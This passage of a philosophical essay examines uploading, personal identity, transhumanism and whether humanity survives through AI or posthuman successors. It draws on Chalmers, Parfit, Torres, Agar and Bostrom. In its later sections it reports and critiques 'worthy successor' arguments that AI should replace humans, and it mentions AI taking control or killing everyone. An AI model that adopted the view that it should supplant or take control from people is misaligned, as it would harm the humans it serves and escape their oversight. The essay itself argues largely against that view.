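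Vinge saw this problem in 1993. He thought a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape than a person. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow. But he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the soul it had originally been, once it had grown great enough and looked back. The later being would contain everything the original was, and vastly more.

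Chalmers and Vinge can both be right. After a series of small changes, the later being may still count as the same person but may care no more about the original's plans than most adults care about what they wanted at four. Few people regret having grown up, though. If the original's main wish was to understand more, a successor that has forgotten everything else could still fulfil it. But 37 percent might be a poor result for someone who mostly wanted to go on loving the same family.

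In experiments using a story about two people who swap bodies, participants gave particular weight to moral character when judging whether someone was still the same person. This suggests that the kind of change matters as well as the amount. An enhancement that doubled someone's memory without affecting their kindness might therefore worry relatives less than a smaller one that made them cruel.

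### The dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, usually say that becoming posthuman would let people escape death and live far better lives. Weir argues that this case combines two incompatible views of identity. People who want the change for these reasons assume that it matters enormously whether the later being is still them, which he thinks makes sense only if identity is a deep fact beyond any patterns or continuities. But they think the change is possible because they take a person to consist of patterns or continuities, which technology could preserve.

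Parfit held that if identity consists only of continuities, it isn't what matters. People could reasonably want someone in the future to remember their lives and carry out their plans, but this wish would be more modest than the usual wish to survive, and would weaken as their connections to that person did. He found some comfort in this view, on which a person's death means only that no later experiences will be connected to the present ones in certain ways. Weir points out that this is very far from the transhumanist view of death as a great tragedy.

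Transhumanists could try to defend the value of survival on the pattern view. Ernest Sosa imagines a man who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces. Sosa's point is that the man shouldn't stop loving cubes, and we shouldn't stop valuing survival when we learn what it consists of. Weir answers with the example of a collector who values amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness. When the collector learns that amethyst is ordinary violet quartz, he has every reason to reconsider its value. The examples differ in whether the discovery removes the feature that made the thing valuable, and people disagree about whether they ever valued survival for some deep fact beyond the pattern.

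David Lewis tried to avoid the problem of uploading one mind to two computers by saying that two people had shared the body all along and that both survive. But if someone destroys the second computer, one of them dies, even though someone psychologically continuous with that person is still running on the first. Wanting a psychologically continuous successor is therefore different from wanting to survive, as Lewis conceded.

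Going back to the further-fact view makes survival important again but gives transhumanists no reason to think they will survive. No scan can detect whether a soul has followed the data. Some transhumanists hope that superintelligent AI will find out. Weir replies that more computing power won't help because there is no evidence about souls to analyze.

The best reply to Weir draws on Chalmers's discussion of giving up the deep view. If there are no deep facts about survival, there are none about surviving until tomorrow in an ordinary body. Concern for one's own future would then have no special justification, but Chalmers finds it impossible to abandon, and nearly everyone else would too. If people came to care about their uploaded futures as they now care about their biological ones, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. Weir's argument would then apply equally to ordinary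 planning for the future, such as saving for a pension. Transhumanists need to show only that uploading is as valuable as ordinary survival, not that survival has some profound value.

This reply works well for perfect replacement, in which nearly all the connections remain, but less well for radical enhancement. Weir argues that people who value the connections should choose changes that preserve as many as possible, which would mean staying fairly human. Transhumanists can answer that people also value knowledge, ability and pleasure, and already give up some connection to their earlier selves to get them. This trade is reasonable, but much less exciting than the prospect of living forever with godlike abilities.

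For anyone unsure which view is right, the choice also depends on what they would lose by waiting. A healthy 40-year-old who thinks a destructive scan has an even chance of killing them would be risking decades of life, while a dying patient with the same doubts would risk only days or weeks. Chalmers would hesitate before destructive uploading but would gladly choose gradual uploading over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

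### What philosophers and other people think

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 931 professional philosophers answered a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 percent believed or leaned towards believing that the traveller survives, and 31 percent that the traveller dies. Their answers depended heavily on their theory of identity.

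| Theory | Share of philosophers | Of these, survival | Of these, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 survey also asked about mind uploading, which it described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, about 54 percent called this death and 27 percent called it survival. Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly split, with 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival. The 2020 survey covered a much broader group of philosophers than the 2009 survey and counted skipped questions differently, so the change between them doesn't show that philosophers became more pessimistic.

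The difference between the two 2020 questions is more informative. The teletransporter builds a biological brain, whereas uploading replaces the brain with a computer, so some philosophers probably doubt that the upload would be conscious. In the same survey, only 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. The uploading question also didn't say whether the replacement was gradual, which Chalmers and Weber consider crucial. The 54 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many philosophers would reject the 100-month procedure.

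People without philosophical training may think survival requires less than philosophers do. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that their judgements were consistent across cases and fitted a very minimal account of what survival takes. If that holds for uploading, clinics' customers may be more easily persuaded than philosophers that a person survives the procedure.

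Agreement would be harder to reach over debts and promises. Protzko and colleagues (2023) asked people who should inherit a person's obligations when mind and body are separated, as in a brain transplant. Some participants assigned the obligations to whoever had the mind, some to whoever had the body, and others divided them between the two. Jurors deciding whether BioDave or DigiDave owed Dave's mortgage would probably split in much the same way.

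## Whether humanity continues through its successors

A transition from present-day humans to machines or heavily altered people could take centuries. No one would need to live through all of it, so something other than a surviving person would have to connect present-day humans to their successors. Latin similarly became Italian without any speaker living through the whole change.

### What could continue

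At least four things could connect humans to whatever comes after them:

- biological descent, in which each generation has parents in the one before;
- membership of the species *Homo sapiens*;
- culture and memory, including languages, knowledge, art and some awareness of earlier people;
- values, meaning what people care about and believe to be right.

Belonging to the human species and having human values and culture nearly always go together today, but it is possible to have one without the other. Suppose a clinic edits an embryo, and the resulting girl grows up healthy and clever but feels no attachment to anyone and sees nothing wrong with cruelty. She has human parents and could have children with an ordinary man, so she belongs to the species by the usual test. Now suppose a company trains an AI on centuries of human writing and makes it kind and honest. It knows more poems and jokes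 than any person, but it has no parents and belongs to no species.

Someone who mainly wants grandchildren would choose the girl as an heir, but someone who has spent forty years collecting folk songs might choose the AI.

Culture can also disappear while the species survives. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines human generations that each start from scratch, unaware of any earlier ones. He thinks the species would survive but much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost.

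| Successor | Descent | Species | Culture and memory | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited girl with alien values | Yes | Yes | She can learn it | No |
| AI trained on human writing | No | No | Mostly | Only if training instilled them |
| Uploaded person | Not biologically | No | Yes | Yes, at first |
| Frick's separate generations | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps some |

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses Frick's example in *‘Humanity’*, and other cases in which people survive but humanity arguably doesn't. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In another, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. If humanity has ended in these cases, then humanity must consist partly of what humans can do or how well they live. It could then also continue without any humans, in beings of another kind with the same abilities.

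Finneron-Burns distinguishes what makes something humanity from what makes humanity valuable. Doctors would still treat the virus's victims as human beings, so it seems more natural to say that humanity had survived but lost much of its value. Conversely, a successor could have everything people value about humanity without being human.

### Successors as descendants

Moravec called the machines he expected "mind children". He pictured them working for people for a while and then leaving to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them. This would continue humanity's culture and memory without its genes.

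Altman's remark that humans will be the first species to "design our own descendants" could describe people merging with AI, or building it and then fading away. It therefore leaves open whether any of those descendants would be human.

In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this as a wish to replace humans with machines. Musk measured humanity's success by what machines would go on to do, though he didn't say that people would disappear.

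In 2002, Gregory Stock expected people to redesign their descendants through genetics. His 2025 book, *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, gives AI the main role. Generation AI means children born after 2022, who will grow up with AI tutors and companions. According to Mindplex's review, *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), Stock regards humans and their technology as one planetary organism, which he calls Metaman. He considers three paths over the next two centuries: AI could wipe people out, people could stay mostly biological with edited genes and implants, or they could upload their minds while those who stayed biological perhaps gradually disappeared.

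Stock dismisses human extinction because AI depends on humans to build and maintain its machinery. This is a weak reason, since he also expects robots to take over labour. His idea of a single organism, Metaman, doesn't help his case much either. A body survives the death of every red blood cell it had a year ago, and Metaman could likewise survive without any humans in it.

Other people want AI to take over whether or not humans merge with it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella holds symposiums about a "worthy successor", an AI so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life in their place. One in 2025 drew AI researchers and philosophers, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says Faggella believes people have a moral duty to create a superior species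 and then step aside.

Shapiro used to agree with this view and still finds the case for it compelling. Unless people have souls, they are physical systems, and no law of engineering makes them the best possible ones. The physicist Max Tegmark compares organisms whose genes fix nearly everything they do, humans, who can learn, and machines that could also redesign their own hardware. Some supporters add that such machines might become morally better than people, so that it would be wrong to hold them back or even to give them human values.

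Better minds than ours may well be possible, but that doesn't mean existing people should make way for them. Parents who meet a kinder, cleverer child than their own have no reason to swap children. An AI with excellent morals would presumably understand this, and might not want the people who made it to step aside.

Another argument, which Torres describes in order to reject, compares replacement by AI to the ordinary succession of generations. According to this argument, one human generation replaces another about every 30 years and nobody objects, so if AI models are fundamentally like people, nobody should object to AI replacing humanity. The comparison is fair in that a slow replacement need not cut any lives short, since almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years anyway. However, most parents want their children and spend about two decades raising them, whereas most of the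 people an AI replaced would have had no such part in making it.

### A merge as extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, argues that even a successful merge would end humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* presents the argument most directly. Altman wants humans and AI to form one team. AI can't become a biological human, so Torres reasons that humans would have to become digital. Digital people would have no biological bodies and wouldn't age, which would make them a new species. If everyone joined, no *Homo sapiens* would remain, so a merge meant to prevent human extinction would cause it.

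The argument works for uploading, which Altman has called "the full-on-crazy version of the merge", but not for the milder versions in his 2017 essay. Someone who has electrodes in their brain or is close friends with a chatbot is still a member of *Homo sapiens*.

Extinction would also require the people who didn't upload to die out. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want their successors to be transformed humans from those who would build new AI to displace humans, but expects both plans to end the species. Torres thinks lasting coexistence is totally implausible because biological people would be useless to their successors and would use up resources.

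That seems too confident. In some of the futures Torres describes, digital beings run on power from vast swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so those beings would lose very little energy by leaving Earth to biological humans. They would still have to be willing to give up that energy, and humans have often destroyed other species for small gains.

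Defenders of the merge can also reject Torres's definition of humanity in favor of a broader one. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes two. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity more broadly still, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By his definition, humanity would survive even if an AI killed every person on Earth, because the AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth.

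This is a good reason not to rely on Bostrom's definition when asking whether people are safe, although he could still call the killing a catastrophe. The narrower definition also has limits. If foresters gradually replace an oak wood with pines, the oak wood is gone but there is still a forest. Similarly, Torres is right that uploading everyone would end *Homo sapiens*, but supporters of the merge may be right that something else worth having would continue.

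The two definitions can hide a serious disagreement. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) points out that two people may both oppose "human extinction" while one wants to preserve the species and the other wants to replace it. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a journalist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. His hesitation is weak evidence of his view, especially since the answer depends on what counts as the human race.

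Even if a merge counted as extinction, people would still have to decide how bad that was. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers think only the process can be bad, because it may involve suffering and early death, and nobody is left afterwards to be harmed. Torres largely agrees. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no more children, the end of the species would not be bad.

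A merge that people chose freely and that killed nobody would then be no worse than voluntary childlessness. Torres's case against Altman therefore depends much less on the end of the species than on the claims that most people wouldn't want to upload, that billionaires would exclude the poor, and that those left behind would be enslaved. These dangers are serious, but a merge could avoid them and still end the species.

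Other philosophers think that being extinct would be bad in itself, because of everything that would then never happen. Some count the happy future lives that would be lost. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years, while some estimates for digital people reach 10^45 per century in this galaxy alone. For anyone who wants the greatest total happiness, these estimates make digital successors look better than biological ones, provided the digital ones are conscious.

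Frick thinks that humanity also has value for its own sake, but Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against adding such a value. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a more modest reason to want people to continue. Valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so people who love singing, family celebrations and jokes have a reason to want those things to go on. An uploaded population might continue all of them, but an AI that only stored recordings would not.

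### Agar's objection to radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar's objection to radical enhancement applies even if the species survives. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, summarises the argument of Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*. Agar argues for what he calls species-relativism, the view that people's values depend on the kind of beings they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would turn them into something else. He also expects radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from those of ordinary people. Even if the enhanced beings were kind, ordinary people would live under a power they couldn't understand.

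James Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar's book argues against, answers that there is no sharp boundary. Fire, glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what people could do without creating a species with separate interests. A woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy to slow ageing is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. Hughes thinks Agar's warning applies much better to superintelligent machines. He recommends that democracies grant them legal rights cautiously, as they earn trust.

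Hughes is right that family ties would survive many changes. But his examples are modest, and Agar was writing about radical enhancement. If each generation differed only slightly from its parents, family feeling might connect each generation to the next, but the last could still find the first incomprehensible.

Species-relativism is less convincing as a rule about what people may want for others. A five-year-old has little use for romantic love or mathematics, but adults are right to want the child to be able to enjoy them one day. Agar could answer that growing up, unlike becoming posthuman, is part of a human life. That answer appeals to people who already value the human form but gives others little reason to value it.

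### What competition could select

Bostrom argued in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* that later competition could remove what people valued in their successors, even if those successors had good ancestry and were carefully designed. Evolution favours whatever reproduces best, and the result may not be worthwhile. Love, play and art may have lasted because they helped human ancestors reproduce, for instance by displaying health and intelligence to possible mates.

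Minds running on computers might be able to prove their abilities more easily by letting others inspect their software. Those that only worked could then earn more, buy more hardware and make more copies of themselves than those that also spent time on activities such as singing.

Bostrom also describes uploads that hire outside programs for particular mental tasks, such as arithmetic, choosing words or running their personal lives. According to Sotala's (2012) summary in *Technology will destroy human nature*, the uploads could end up handing over all their thinking to programs that are not conscious, and the economy would continue to grow with nobody there to enjoy it.

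A small advantage would be enough if competition lasted. Suppose that 1 percent of minds only work, while the other 99 percent spend some time on leisure and so multiply 5 percent more slowly. After the workers have doubled n times, their share of the population is:

share = 1 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−0.05n))

The workers become a majority after about 133 doublings and reach 99 percent after about 265. If they doubled every month, they would reach these points in about 11 and 22 years. If they doubled once every 25-year human generation, they would take more than 3,300 years to become a majority. Bostrom's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for concern about uploads and AI than about genetically edited humans.

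For this outcome to occur, copies would have to inherit the habits of their originals, and leisure would have to cost more than it brought in. If play made workers more inventive, competition might preserve it. Unconscious programs would also have to be able to do all the work, and Sotala lists an inability to hand over thought to such programs among the possible obstacles. If Chalmers is right that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, programs organised like a brain would be conscious, but cheaper programs might be organised quite differently.

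Competition would also have to continue unrestrained. Bostrom's remedy is a single authority, such as a world government, that could tax or forbid the most ruthless strategies. That much power would itself be dangerous. Secure property rights might protect some of what people value with less risk, because minds that spend time on leisure could keep their hardware even as their share of the population fell.

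Constant work need not make an emulated worker miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto such a worker. Readers would hate never seeing their families again, but a mind copied from someone who loves the job might be happy, so competition might make life narrower without making it painful.

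Supporters of a worthy successor to humanity need it to stay worthy. They might choose the first AI with great care and still have no influence over how a thousand rounds of competition would change its copies.

### Deciding for later generations

Whoever begins such a change makes a decision for people who can't yet object. Parents do this when they choose a child's language, school or religion, though the child can usually reject some of it later. McKibben thought genes were harder to rebel against, and a change to the whole species could be harder still. Speakers revived Hebrew as an everyday language after many centuries. But if the last biological humans had died or uploaded, their successors could bring back biological humans only from stored DNA, and only if they wanted to.

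Humanity's successors might not object to what they had become, because the change would have shaped their judgement of it. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), an imaginary posthuman tells a present-day human how good its life is and writes, "I hope you will become me." Such approval is poor evidence that the change was good, because whoever designed the successors could have built it in. Yet people today also judge human life with brains that evolved to find it worth living. A change would be easier to defend if it left later people able to criticise it than if it made them satisfied with whatever they got.

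The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that people act so that the effects are "not destructive of the future possibility of such life", meaning the life of beings who can take moral responsibility. Torres treats this rule as one reason to think extinction is bad in itself. The rule would allow a good deal of enhancement, and perhaps uploading, but it would forbid risking the economy without conscious beings that Bostrom describes.

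In practice, a few companies are making many of the decisions, rather than a whole generation choosing together. Even those companies' employees may not feel responsible. The AI developer whom Teslo met in San Francisco spoke as if someone else had already decided what humans would be for. Altman once said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

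A generation that refuses enhancement also decides for later generations. If it banned a safe technique that could prevent dementia or make people more intelligent, it would be choosing unenhanced brains for its children. At about 130 million births a year, a 25-year delay would affect more than three billion people, none of whom would have agreed to it.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats leaving people unaltered as a neutral choice, but the two decisions still aren't equal, because the next generation can usually lift a ban but may be unable to undo an enhancement. That is a strong reason to delay permanent changes to the whole species, but a much weaker reason to delay treatments that adults can stop taking. The case for waiting is weakest when delay could have permanent consequences, for example if AI took control in the meantime or if people died out from a danger that more intelligent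 people would have prevented.
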